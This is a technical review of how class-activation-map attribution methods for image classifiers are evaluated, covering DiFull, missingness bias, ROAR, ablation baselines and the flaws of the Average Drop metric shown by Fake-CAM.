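Setting the weights of a region's connections to zero guarantees that the region cannot affect the output. Blacking out its pixels is a weaker guarantee because, as Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) explain in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, a blacked-out patch can still influence a network through its shape and location.

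The original experiments used VGG11 and ResNet18, with 2,000 heat maps per method in each test. The GridPG maps came from 500 grids with four maps each, and the DiFull maps came from 1,000 grids with one map for each twin. Rao and colleagues present the scores as box plots without tabulating the values, but they describe clear differences. The table summarises their description for VGG11, with all methods applied to the last convolutional layer.

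| Method | GridPG | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | localises well | highlights both twins |
| Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | poor for about half of the maps | highlight both twins |
| Layer-CAM | poor for about half of the maps | perfect |
| Activation times gradient | localises well | near perfect |
| Occlusion | localises well | good |
| RISE | poor for about half of the maps | poor for about half of the maps |

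Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM fail DiFull for the same reason as in the example of the two dogs. A feature map that responds to a butterfly's wings, for example, is active in both butterfly pictures, and its single weight brightens both. For the last layer of ResNet18, the difference between Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM follows from their formulas. Grad-CAM's weights are the same, up to a constant, as if the head used all four images, so cutting the connections has no effect on its map. Ablation-CAM's weights change because each drop in score depends only on activity in the connected image. This should darken the two images of other classes, but it can't separate the two butterfly pictures.

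Occlusion avoids this problem. Hiding a disconnected image leaves the class score unchanged, so the image gets an importance of zero. The hybrids lose this advantage of perturbation when they multiply a measured effect by a whole feature map.

Occlusion scores slightly lower at later layers, where its square is large compared with the grid. Rao and colleagues used a square 16 pixels wide on the 448-pixel-wide image and 5 cells wide on the feature maps. ResNet18's last feature maps for the whole grid are 14 cells wide, so the square covers more than a third of the width. If it straddles the border between two images, both get credit for the drop in the output.

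The other perturbation method, RISE, does badly throughout. Rao and colleagues attribute this to its random masks. If a mask keeps both the connected image and part of a disconnected one, RISE credits both for the resulting confidence, and averaging over 1,000 masks does not remove this error. Some trials with 6,000 masks gave similar results.

Using more masks would also not remove the positive value that RISE's original formula gives to irrelevant pixels. If the average confidence is 0.30 over all masks and 0.36 over masks that keep a typical pixel of the right image, even a noise-free map scores only 0.36/(0.36 + 3 × 0.30) = 0.29. But about half of the maps localise well, which would not happen if they all had this problem, so noise was probably the main cause here.

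Score-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM may do worse on GridPG because they cannot use evidence against a class to lower the heatmap over the other images in the grid. Score-CAM's softmax makes every weight positive, and the other two discard negative gradients. Ablation-CAM allows negative weights, so its weakness on GridPG must have another explanation.

### Comparing all methods at the same layer

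Rao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare CAM-type methods at the last convolutional layer with other methods at the input image. They treated everything before a chosen layer as preprocessing and applied each method at the input, a middle layer and the last layer.

Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage then disappeared. Multiplying the pixels by their gradients gives a noisy map that barely reflects the grid. The same calculation at the last layer, which is also HiResCAM's formula, localises about as well as Grad-CAM on GridPG and nearly always passes DiFull.

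CAM-type methods did badly when moved to the input. Apart from Layer-CAM, they highlighted edges all over the grid regardless of class, and their median GridPG scores were below the 0.25 of a uniform map. This is expected because the input has only red, green and blue channels, and a weighted sum of those is a tinted copy of the picture, however the method obtains the weights.

The 2023 paper extends the tests to seven networks, among them VGG19, ResNet152 and GoogLeNet, and finds the same trends. Both Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM localise poorly except near the last layer. Rao and colleagues conclude that activation times gradient at the last layer can replace Grad-CAM when a coarse map is enough. They also call DiFull a "coarse sanity check" that a faithful method must pass but an unfaithful one may also pass, because the test cannot evaluate the pattern of brightness inside the connected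 image.

They also tested a milder version, DiPart. Each image still has its own head, but the convolutional layers process the whole grid, so receptive fields near a border extend into the neighbouring image. The results were almost the same as for DiFull. On VGG11, pixel-level gradient methods highlighted only a narrow band around the connected image. By the same calculation as for VGG-16, the receptive fields of VGG11's last layer are 134 pixels wide and reach up to 67 pixels from their centres. The narrow band suggests that pixels near the edge of a receptive field usually have little influence. The part of the picture that HiResCAM wrongly left dark in the unusable-strip test may therefore matter less than its size suggests, although neither study measured this.

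### Do the results apply to ordinary networks?

No ordinary classifier has a band of weights fixed at zero or a separate head for each quarter of the picture. Many, including ResNets, GoogLeNets and DenseNets, also end in average pooling and one linear layer, which makes one number per feature map exactly right. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM's map at the last layer is then the same as CAM's and Grad-CAM's. For someone explaining the last layer of an unmodified ResNet-50, the objection is correct. The head ignores no position, and the error that these tests expose cannot occur. (Ablation-CAM still counts activation strength twice, and the mismatch between cells and pixels remains.)

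But this defence doesn't help the hybrids much. Removal can improve on gradients only when the head is nonlinear, and researchers have mostly shown such an improvement in VGG-16 and AlexNet, whose heads consist of fully connected layers. These layers have separate weights for each position, which a single number per feature map cannot represent. The exception would be a head that averages over positions and then applies several nonlinear layers, since it is nonlinear but treats all positions alike.

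In an unmodified VGG-16, the weights differ between positions but aren't zero over a whole region, so the error should be smaller than in the tests. It is hard to say how much smaller, and Draelos and Carin's measurements don't show this because they too replaced the heads of their networks. Their CT example suggests that the error can be large enough to mislead.

The defence also fails for earlier layers. Even in a ResNet, the layers between a middle feature map and the class score include convolutions and ReLUs, so the effect of an activation varies with its surroundings and position. Object detectors are a more natural counterpart to DiFull, because the score for one box depends mainly on features near that box. Rao and colleagues mention another case, networks that have learned to rely on a fixed region of the image. That could happen with medical scans or factory cameras, where the relevant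 part is always in the same place.

Someone who knows which positions the head uses can black out the rest of the heat map. The danger is greatest when nobody knows which positions it uses, and people usually make a heat map to find that out.

### Related tests from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 extended abstract by Taimeskhanov and colleagues repeats their earlier figures without new experiments. Other recent studies use the images to control what is relevant and leave the network's connections intact.

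In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise six kinds of geometric shape, such as filled and empty circles, placed on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, so the background carries no information about the class, and the networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy on backgrounds not used in training. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore count any highlighted background as an error. They tested ordinary architectures, including ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, which partly answers the objection about artificial networks.

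The guarantee is weaker than in DiFull, however, because a background that does not help to predict the class can still change the output. For instance, a round hat in the scene might look like a circle, and a faithful map should then highlight the hat. The pixels just outside a shape also matter, because the network can detect an edge only by comparing both sides. The study includes Score-CAM and Layer-CAM but not Ablation-CAM, and it mainly aims to find out which evaluation scores can be trusted.

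In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) use GridPG to test twelve methods, including Ablation-CAM, Layer-CAM, occlusion and RISE, on five ImageNet networks. They add random noise to the image many times and count a pixel as important only if it reliably stays among the brightest in the heatmap. RISE, which did so badly in the earlier grid tests, is one of the two methods with the best balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness. This may be partly because the new scoring uses only the order of the pixels, so it no longer matters that RISE gives irrelevant pixels a positive value. As in the original GridPG, all four images can affect the output, so this test cannot show that a highlighted region had no possible effect.

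## What zeroed feature maps and blacked-out pixels do to a network

When Score-CAM darkens all but one region of an image, or Ablation-CAM sets a feature map to zero, the class score may change because evidence is gone or because the altered image or activations are unlike any that occurred in training. Channel weights measured this way mix the two effects.

### Black patches and "crossword puzzle"

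In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues measured how black pixels by themselves affect a classifier. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet validation images into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of the patches. A ResNet-50 correctly classified one image as a flatworm, but with some patches blacked out, it classified the same image as a "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing.

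The same drift appears across the dataset. On intact images, ResNet-50's predictions spread about evenly over the thousand classes. When Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of each image, the predictions concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least conspicuous patches first, which mostly lie in the background. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones.

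Lost evidence can't be the main reason ResNet-50 does badly when patches are blacked out, because ViT-S, a small vision transformer, did well with the same patches missing. A transformer accepts any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could drop the tokens of the removed patches instead of painting the patches black. ViT-S's predictions then mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class, and they remained evenly spread. Some of this robustness comes from the architecture, since ViT-S did much better than ResNet-50 even with black pixels, though not as well as with dropped tokens.

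VGG-16 and Inception-v3 behaved similarly to ResNet-50, and filling the patches with the average colour or random colours instead of black made little difference. Using very large patches reduced the bias, as did blurring the patches instead of filling them. But Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise pictures they had blurred completely, so blurring leaves some of the evidence in place.

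The bias can make an explanation unreliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, which hides random combinations of patches, with eight filler colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations from any two colours agreed little more than two random explanations would.

### What this means for Score-CAM

Jain and colleagues did not test Score-CAM, so applying their result to it is an inference. Score-CAM's masks probably disrupt the network less for a given hidden area. They are enlarged from a coarse grid by interpolation, which gives them soft edges and a few large blobs that look less like a crossword than scattered black squares do. But they often hide much more than a quarter of the picture, since many late feature maps are active in only a few cells. Judging by the patch experiments, filling the hidden areas with the average colour, as InterpretDL and TorchCAM do, helps little.

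The bias does no harm if it is equal for all masks. Suppose the class score under mask $k$ is $e_k + b_k$, where $e_k$ comes from the evidence still visible and $b_k$ from the mask itself. A softmax over the masks' class scores cancels a constant $b$, just as it cancels the score of the baseline image. But ResNet-50's predictions depended on which patches were black, so $b_k$ presumably varies with the mask's shape. If $b_k$ is 1 higher for one mask than for another, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of 2.72. One could estimate $b_k$ by putting the same mask on unrelated pictures and averaging the class scores, but this would take many more forward passes.

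In versions of Score-CAM that use confidences, a mask can also lower the confidence in a class by raising the score of another one. Suppose the network gives "dog" a score of 8 on a masked picture and its only serious competitor a score of 5, so the confidence in "dog" is 0.95. If the outline of the mask also raises the score of "crossword puzzle" to 9, the confidence in "dog" falls to 0.27, although the dog is as visible as before and its score hasn't changed.

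Dropping a vision transformer's tokens would avoid the need for filler pixels. But Score-CAM's masks can take any value between 0 and 1, and a token can only be kept or dropped, so Score-CAM would first have to round each mask value to 0 or 1.

### Retraining the network: ROAR

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposes retraining the network to separate the effect of lost evidence from the effect of the images looking unfamiliar to it. Its test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), grades heat maps in four steps.

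1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 50 per cent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network's training images contain the filler throughout its training, so the filler is no longer outside the training distribution. If the network's accuracy is still low, the removed pixels must have held information that the remaining pixels lack.

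A control with randomly chosen pixels shows how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images look unfamiliar. ResNet-50 classifies 76.68 per cent of intact ImageNet images correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels, the same network got 0.5 per cent right, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Retraining thus recovered about 63 of the 76 points lost. Isolated pixels scattered over a flat background are an extreme case. An image masked by Score-CAM looks less odd, and hiding a connected region also destroys more information than removing pixels throughout the image.

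They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell early, as it would under a good ranking. When they retrained it, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features, 75 per cent of the total, were gone.

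ROAR tests retrained networks rather than the network that the heat maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the result therefore indicates how well a method finds the important features of the dataset. If a classifier recognises dogs by their heads alone, a faithful map marks the heads. But a network retrained without the heads can learn to use the paws, so its accuracy may hardly fall, and the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the problem of redundant features. The new network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes, so a bird-shaped hole can still reveal that the image showed a bird.

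Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that the test also gives better scores to smooth maps. They applied it to two pixel-removal methods that don't use the network, on a dataset of 200 bird species.

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One random rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

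(Accuracy after retraining in per cent; ROAR counts lower as better.)

By this measure, the random rectangle is a far better explanation than the random pixels, although neither contains any information about the network. Blurring existing heat maps improved their average grade in 76 of 81 comparisons. Grad-CAM was the exception, with mixed results, because its maps are already coarse and smooth. CAM-type methods therefore have an advantage over methods that rate single pixels. In a ROAR test on small images, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found Grad-CAM slightly ahead of the method it proposes, and smoothing the new method's maps closed the gap.

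Hooker and colleagues tested no CAM methods, and testing the hybrids would take a lot of computing time because ROAR needs a heat map for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. At the 2.04 seconds per image that Byun and Lee measured for Score-CAM, generating the heat maps would take a month on one graphics card, before any retraining.

Retraining can also help more directly. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the patches blacked out, masking changed its answers much less readily. Score-CAM would probably give cleaner weights for such a network. This is useful to someone who has yet to train a classifier, but it doesn't help explain an existing one.

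### When zero means "absent"

After a ReLU, a feature map full of zeros is often normal. A bicycle-wheel detector outputs all zeros for most photographs, so the head received many such maps during training. Ablating the wheel map in a photograph of a bicycle may still create a new combination, because the detectors for spokes, saddle and handlebars all remain active.

For some features, zero isn't a neutral value even when nothing else is zeroed. A feature may be active in every picture, perhaps because it responds to ordinary texture. The head's other weights were then learned with this feature always contributing a certain amount. Setting it to zero creates a state that never occurred in training, and the drop in score is weak evidence about the picture in question.

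In layers without a ReLU, values can be negative, so zero may lie in the middle of the range and stand for a moderate amount of the feature. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, plotted the values of individual units in the attention layers of a language model. Most units were centred on zero, but a minority were not, and one had two peaks, neither at zero. The average is also a poor replacement for such a unit's value, because it may fall between the peaks, where the unit's value rarely lies.

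Transformer tokens are worse still. ViT-ReciproCAM keeps one patch token (or a few) along with the class token and sets the others to zero, but a zeroed token still takes part in attention. The layer gives each token a share proportional to the exponential of its attention score. If the kept patch has a score of 2 and the 195 zeroed patches have a score of 0, then, leaving the class token aside, the kept patch receives

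$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 195} \approx 3.7\%$$

of the attention, and the supposedly absent patches receive the rest. Dropping the tokens would give the kept patch all of it. This dilution may be one reason why the single-patch version did so much worse than the version that keeps a neighbourhood of 3 by 3 patches.

### A baseline that reverses two weights

The usual alternative to zero is the average value over many images. The choice can change which feature map counts as more important. For example, a network's class score might be the mean of one feature map plus the mean of another, minus 3. The first map responds to texture and is always active, with an average of 9 over the dataset. The second responds to dogs' faces and averages only 0.5, since most pictures contain no dog. In the picture being explained, the means are 10 and 3, so the class score is 10.

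| | Texture map | Face map |
|---|---|---|
| Mean in this picture | 10 | 3 |
| Average over the dataset | 9 | 0.5 |
| Weight with zero as the baseline | 10/10 = 1.0 | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| Weight with the average as the baseline | 1/10 = 0.1 | 2.5/10 = 0.25 |

Texture matters more than three times as much as the face when the baseline is zero, but the face matters two and a half times as much as texture when the baseline is the average. Neither result is wrong, because the baselines measure different things. Zero measures how much a feature map contributes to the score, while the average measures how much the map distinguishes this picture from a typical one. Someone asking why the network classified this photograph as a dog probably wants the second measurement.

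Even so, swapping the average into Ablation-CAM would not simply improve it. With a linear head, where $w_k$ is the head's weight for the map, $m_k$ the map's mean and $\mu_k$ its average over the dataset, the drop is

$$w_k (m_k - \mu_k) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} w_k \big(A_{ij}^k - \mu_k\big)$$

so the quantity to spread over the picture is the difference from the average. Ablation-CAM multiplies by $A^k$ itself. Suppose the face map is blank in a picture without a dog. Replacing it with the average would raise the "dog" score, which is a real finding about the picture, but multiplying the resulting weight by a blank map leaves no trace of it. Zero at least has the same meaning in the network and in the heat map, as Jung and Oh pointed out.

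Filling a sparse feature map with its average may also produce a less typical activation than filling it with zeros. A wheel detector is blank in most images and strongly active at a few positions in others, so a map with the same faint value in every cell resembles neither case. A head that averages over positions produces the same output for a uniform map as for a concentrated one with the same mean, but the fully connected layers of VGG-16 can produce different outputs.

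### Experiments with other baselines

Most of the research on this choice concerns language models. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It deletes information that the model needs, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives signals that contradict each other. They call this spoofing. To keep it to a minimum, they search for the constant that does the least damage on average over many inputs:

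$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

where $M(X)$ is the model's normal output, $M_A(X, a)$ its output with the constant $a$ in place of component $A$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. Any other replacement that ignores the input deletes the same information, so if it does more damage, the excess must be spoofing.

They tried this on GPT-2 small, a language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They replaced one attention head or one feed-forward block at a time. As a reference, they used the component's value on the same sentence with other names, which removes the relevant information and leaves nearly everything else unchanged.

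| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this replacement's damage (median) | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random other sentence | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, then, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing was spoofing. Zero also ranked the components least accurately.

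Other work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to cut a model down to the parts needed for one task, and had to keep more parts when it zeroed the rest than when it replaced them with averages. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a component, so it repeats its main experiments with averages.

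Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting the input, adding random noise to key words and swapping them for similar words. Their results show how an unusual state can disrupt a model. In the sentences about Mary and John, certain attention heads copy the correct name, to which they normally give an attention probability of 0.58. When the names were swapped, these heads attended to the other name. When noise was added, they split their attention between the two names, with probabilities of 0.26 and 0.21, so the noise had broken the mechanism as well as hidden the information. Zhang and Nanda did not compare replacing values with zero and replacing them with the average, but they extend the warning to any intervention that feeds a model or its inner layers unusual values, including ablation.

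It is uncertain how much of this applies to image classifiers. In a transformer, each layer receives the sum of the earlier layers' outputs, so all later layers come to depend on a component's average output as a constant. Zeroing the component removes that constant from all their inputs. By contrast, a feature map in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 feeds only the head, and it has passed through a ReLU.

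Pochinkov and colleagues made the only direct comparison of replacement values on images, using a vision transformer and 1,000 ImageNet images. The model's normal accuracy was 80.32 per cent. When they ablated a random half of the units in its attention layers, accuracy fell to 48.65 per cent with zeros, 48.65 with averages and 47.72 with each unit's most common value, so the choice among these three made little difference. With values taken from images of random pixels, it fell to 39.29. But if most of these units are centred on zero, as in the language model they also tested, the zero and average baselines are nearly the same, and we can't learn much from the experiment about features that are always active after a ReLU.

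Li and Janson's method could be adapted to Ablation-CAM by searching for one constant for each feature map. The search would have to use many images, because a constant tuned to a single image could restore the information it is supposed to remove.

### Networks that make up for a missing part

Even with a perfect baseline, removal can understate a feature's importance if later layers compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different prompt, a later attention layer often contributed more to the predicted word than before, and some later feed-forward layers that normally lower that word's score lowered it less. At middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the loss.

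McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so teaches it to do without them. Dropout therefore does not explain their result.

Suppose a component adds 10 to a score, but removing it lowers the score by only 3. One possibility is that a later component always subtracts 70 per cent of whatever the first one adds. The first component's net contribution is then 3, and removal measures it correctly. Another possibility is that a backup component adds 7 only when the first is removed. The first component was then contributing 10, and removal understates it.

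Later studies favour the first explanation, at least in part. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that the last-layer neurons that did most of the repair after an attention head was removed were nearly always ones that normally work against the prediction. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually varied the strength of a signal, instead of deleting it, in four language models that judge whether statements are true. Of 81 later components, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, 52 by opposing it and 16 by reinforcing it. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition is already there in the intact model and that deletion releases it.

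Whether an image classifier can compensate for a removed feature map depends mostly on how many layers follow it. ResNet-50's linear head cannot compensate for a map missing from the last convolutional layer, but VGG-16's fully connected head might partly do so. If the map is removed at an earlier layer, both networks could compensate much as language models do.

Image classifiers contain redundant units. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter for most classes, some for only a few and some for none, and that different units represent the same features. After about 80 per cent of the filters in the two most important layers were removed, further training brought accuracy back to within 4 percentage points of its original level. That recovery required changing the weights, so it differs from compensation within a single forward pass.

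### One feature map among hundreds

Defenders of Ablation-CAM can reply that it disturbs the network far less than Score-CAM does. If the 512 feature maps of VGG-16 were all equally strong, setting one to zero would change the layer's values by

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert_2}{\lVert A \rVert_2} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{512}} \approx 4.4\%$$

where $A'$ stands for the layer after the removal. A mask that hides four fifths of a picture, with equally strong pixels everywhere, changes the input by $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 89 per cent. The gap is smaller for the feature maps that matter most, because these tend to be the strongest. Removing one that is ten times as strong as each of the other 511 changes the layer by 40 per cent.

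Two earlier results for VGG-16 support the defence. Fu and colleagues predicted the drops in class score quite well from gradients taken with all feature maps intact, which would not work if zeroing a map changed the head's output erratically. On ImageNet, Ablation-CAM's weights came close to Jung and Oh's Shapley weights, which average over states with anywhere from none to all of the other maps set to zero. The two sets of weights should differ more if the head behaved erratically with nearly all maps zeroed. Neither result shows that zero is the right baseline, since both comparisons use it.

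Even a small disturbance can mislead, because the change in the output is also small and may still come mostly from strangeness. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on image classifiers. They replaced the output of one block of layers with its average and recorded the loss of accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Then they applied a disturbance of the same size at the same place, but shuffled its channels so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. Any extra loss of accuracy from the real ablation must come from the lost content.

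On the smallest MambaVision network, which combines attention with another kind of sequence layer, real ablation caused an average loss of 0.34 percentage points. The shuffled version caused nearly the same loss, with the difference, averaged over blocks, between −0.044 and +0.016 points. The test detected lost content on two pure transformers, where real ablation was worse than the shuffled version by up to 4.2 points on DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 on Swin-T. Removing a small part therefore sometimes measures what that part computed, but it can also measure little more than how sensitive the network is at that place.

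These experiments replaced whole blocks with averages and measured accuracy over a dataset, not the class score of a single picture. Running the same control on single feature maps would directly test the defence of Ablation-CAM. This test is hardly necessary for a ResNet-50, because a linear head responds to each feature map in the same way whatever state the others are in. Off-distribution states are therefore not a concern at the last layer, but the choice of baseline still is.

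The defence doesn't cover every method that works on feature maps. Recipro-CAM sets 48 of the 49 positions in ResNet-50's last layer to zero. The class scores remain exact because ResNet-50's head is linear, but with a nonlinear head the method would depend on how the network responds to an almost blank layer. Score-CAM depends on the network's response to masked images even on ResNet-50, since those images pass through every convolution and ReLU.

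## Fake-CAM and the scores used to rank the methods

Score-CAM sets its weights by measuring the network's response to masked pictures, and researchers most often rank CAM methods by the same response. One score based on it is Average Drop, but a heat map that contains no information can get an almost perfect Average Drop. In their August 2026 review, Eshghi and colleagues still describe progress mainly through such scores, reporting, for example, that ScoreCAM++ sharply lowers Average Drop on VGG-19.

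### A map that highlights everything

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues introduced a map called Fake-CAM in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*. Its value is 1 everywhere except the top-left pixel, where it is 0. The map is the same for every picture, class and network. Multiplying a photograph by it blackens only that pixel, so the network's confidence hardly changes.

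| Method | Average Drop, VGG-16 (lower is better) | Average Increase, VGG-16 (higher is better) | Average Drop, ResNet-101 | Average Increase, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 29.38 | 29.35 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 11.38 | 42.07 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 7.20 | 47.93 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 0.36 | 43.98 |

Fake-CAM has by far the best Average Drop on all six networks tested. The paper says it also has the best Average Increase on all six, but Score-CAM is ahead on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101 in the paper's own results.

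Average Increase fails because it counts how often the confidence rises and ignores by how much. Blackening one pixel changes the confidence by a tiny amount, upwards in nearly half of the pictures, and each of these rises counts as a full success. Zhang and colleagues proposed Average Gain, which measures the size of the rise:

$$\text{Average Gain} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\, O_i - Y_i)}{1 - Y_i}$$

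As before, $Y_i$ is the confidence for the full image and $O_i$ is the confidence for the masked one. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is a gain of 20 per cent, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.5001 is a gain of 0.02 per cent. Fake-CAM would normally score close to zero.

Fake-CAM also does badly on deletion, where lower scores are better. On VGG-16 it scores 32.87, while the real methods score between 8.82 and 11.59, and it comes last on the other five networks too. Insertion is less reliable for detecting Fake-CAM. On VGG-16 its insertion score of 35.70 beats Grad-CAM's 19.56, although nearly all its pixels are tied and their order depends on how the software breaks ties. Byun and Lee, and also Pham, cite Fake-CAM as evidence against all four scores, but the published deletion figures are evidence in favor of that score.

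### Grading a method by its own rule

Fake-CAM is easy to spot because its map is visibly blank. A less obvious problem arises when a method sets its weights using nearly the same measurement later used to score it.

Wang and colleagues weight each feature map by the network's output for the image masked with that map, and then evaluate Score-CAM by the network's output for the image masked with the finished heat map. To see how closely the two are related, suppose that the output $f$ were linear in the masked image, and that the heat map were a sum of the masks $H^k$ with weights that add up to 1. Then

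$$f\Big(X \odot \sum_k \alpha_k H^k\Big) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, f(X \odot H^k)$$

Average Drop measures the left side, and Score-CAM computes its weights from the values $f(X \odot H^k)$ on the right. If three masks give confidences of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, equal weights give the heat map a confidence of 0.40, while weights proportional to the confidences give 0.62. If the full image has a confidence of 0.8, the Average Drop falls from 50 to 23 per cent simply because the method put more weight on the masks that score well. This gives Score-CAM a good chance of beating other methods on Average Drop, but doesn't guarantee it, because real networks aren't linear and Score-CAM adds up the original feature maps rather than the stretched ones.

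Opti-CAM goes further by optimising almost the same quantity that Average Drop measures. $Y_i$ is fixed for a given picture, so lowering the drop means raising $O_i$, and Opti-CAM adjusts its weights to raise the class score of the same masked picture. The only real differences are that Opti-CAM maximises the class score instead of the confidence, and that a picture's drop can't fall any further once $O_i$ reaches $Y_i$. Average Gain measures the increase beyond that point, so it suits Opti-CAM even better.

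A win on Average Drop shows that the bright part of the picture is enough, on its own, for the network to recognise the class. This can be useful, for instance for cropping photographs without losing the class. It doesn't show that the network relied on that part when given the whole picture, or that the rest had no effect. In the picture with two clues that can replace each other, a map that marks only one has an Average Drop of zero, even though the other would also have been enough.

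When a test favors a method, a poor result is more informative than a good one. In Jung and Oh's comparison on ImageNet, masking images with Score-CAM's maps raised the network's confidence less often than masking them with Grad-CAM's did, even though a test based on masked images should have favored Score-CAM.

Average Drop is a fairer test of Ablation-CAM, which sets its weights by removing feature maps inside the network and never masks the image. The score therefore measures something the method has not already measured.

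### The same number of pixels for each method

Average Drop also favours maps that leave more of the image visible, and Fake-CAM is the extreme case. Keeping the same number of pixels for every method controls for this. Desai and Ramaswamy did so for Grad-CAM++ in their supplement and reported the following Average Drops on VGG-16.

| Pixels kept | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Ablation-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
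| 20% | 61.33 | 45.15 | 41.52 |
| 30% | 60.01 | 43.36 | 38.85 |
| 50% | 53.29 | 40.28 | 34.45 |

(Lower is better.)

Grad-CAM++ comes last by a wide margin. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who developed it, had found the reverse on the same network, with Grad-CAM++ almost ten points ahead. They had not held the area of the maps constant, and Desai and Ramaswamy attribute the earlier result to Grad-CAM++'s maps covering a larger area.

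Poppi and colleagues' figures support this explanation. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++'s maps are on average twice as bright as Grad-CAM's (44 per cent of the maximum against 22), and its Average Drop is less than half as large (12.82 against 32.99). Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients, so on a network with a linear head it discards every feature map that counts against the class and highlights more of the picture. Desai and Ramaswamy left such networks out of this comparison because they believed the two methods were equivalent on them, but these figures show that they are not.

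Fixing the area removes most of Grad-CAM++'s original ten-point lead, but whether it puts the method behind Grad-CAM seems to depend on the network and on details of the code. Wang and colleagues also kept half of the pixels for each method on VGG-16, and they found Grad-CAM++ about two points ahead. On AlexNet, with 20 per cent of the pixels kept, Desai and Ramaswamy found Grad-CAM++ slightly ahead, with a score of 78.16 against Grad-CAM's 80.65 (lower is better).

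### One layer earlier

The choice of layer can matter more than the area. Poppi and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on VGG-16 with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and reported an Average Drop of 66.42. Cai used the same method, network and images and reported 22.67.

Cai's experiments suggest a reason. A network's last convolutional layer normally feeds a ReLU, and Cai tried taking the feature maps both before and after it.

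| Weights on VGG-16 | Average Drop after the ReLU | Average Drop before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random, between −1 and 1 | 72.39 | 74.95 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 22.44 | 67.26 |
| XGrad-CAM | 20.42 | 77.24 |

XGrad-CAM is the best of the methods Cai tested on this network when it uses the values after the ReLU, but it is worse than random weights when it uses the values before the ReLU. Poppi and colleagues applied every method to the "last convolutional layer" and report 73.84 for XGrad-CAM, about what random weights get in Cai's test. This suggests they may have used the values before the ReLU, although their 32.88 for Grad-CAM++ fits neither of Cai's columns. Cai also explained a different output (the class score plus the logarithm of the confidence), which lowers Average Drop too.

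If this is right, the 40-point gap between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM in the Fake-CAM study is weak evidence about gradients themselves. Jung and Oh found a gap of 2 points on the same network.

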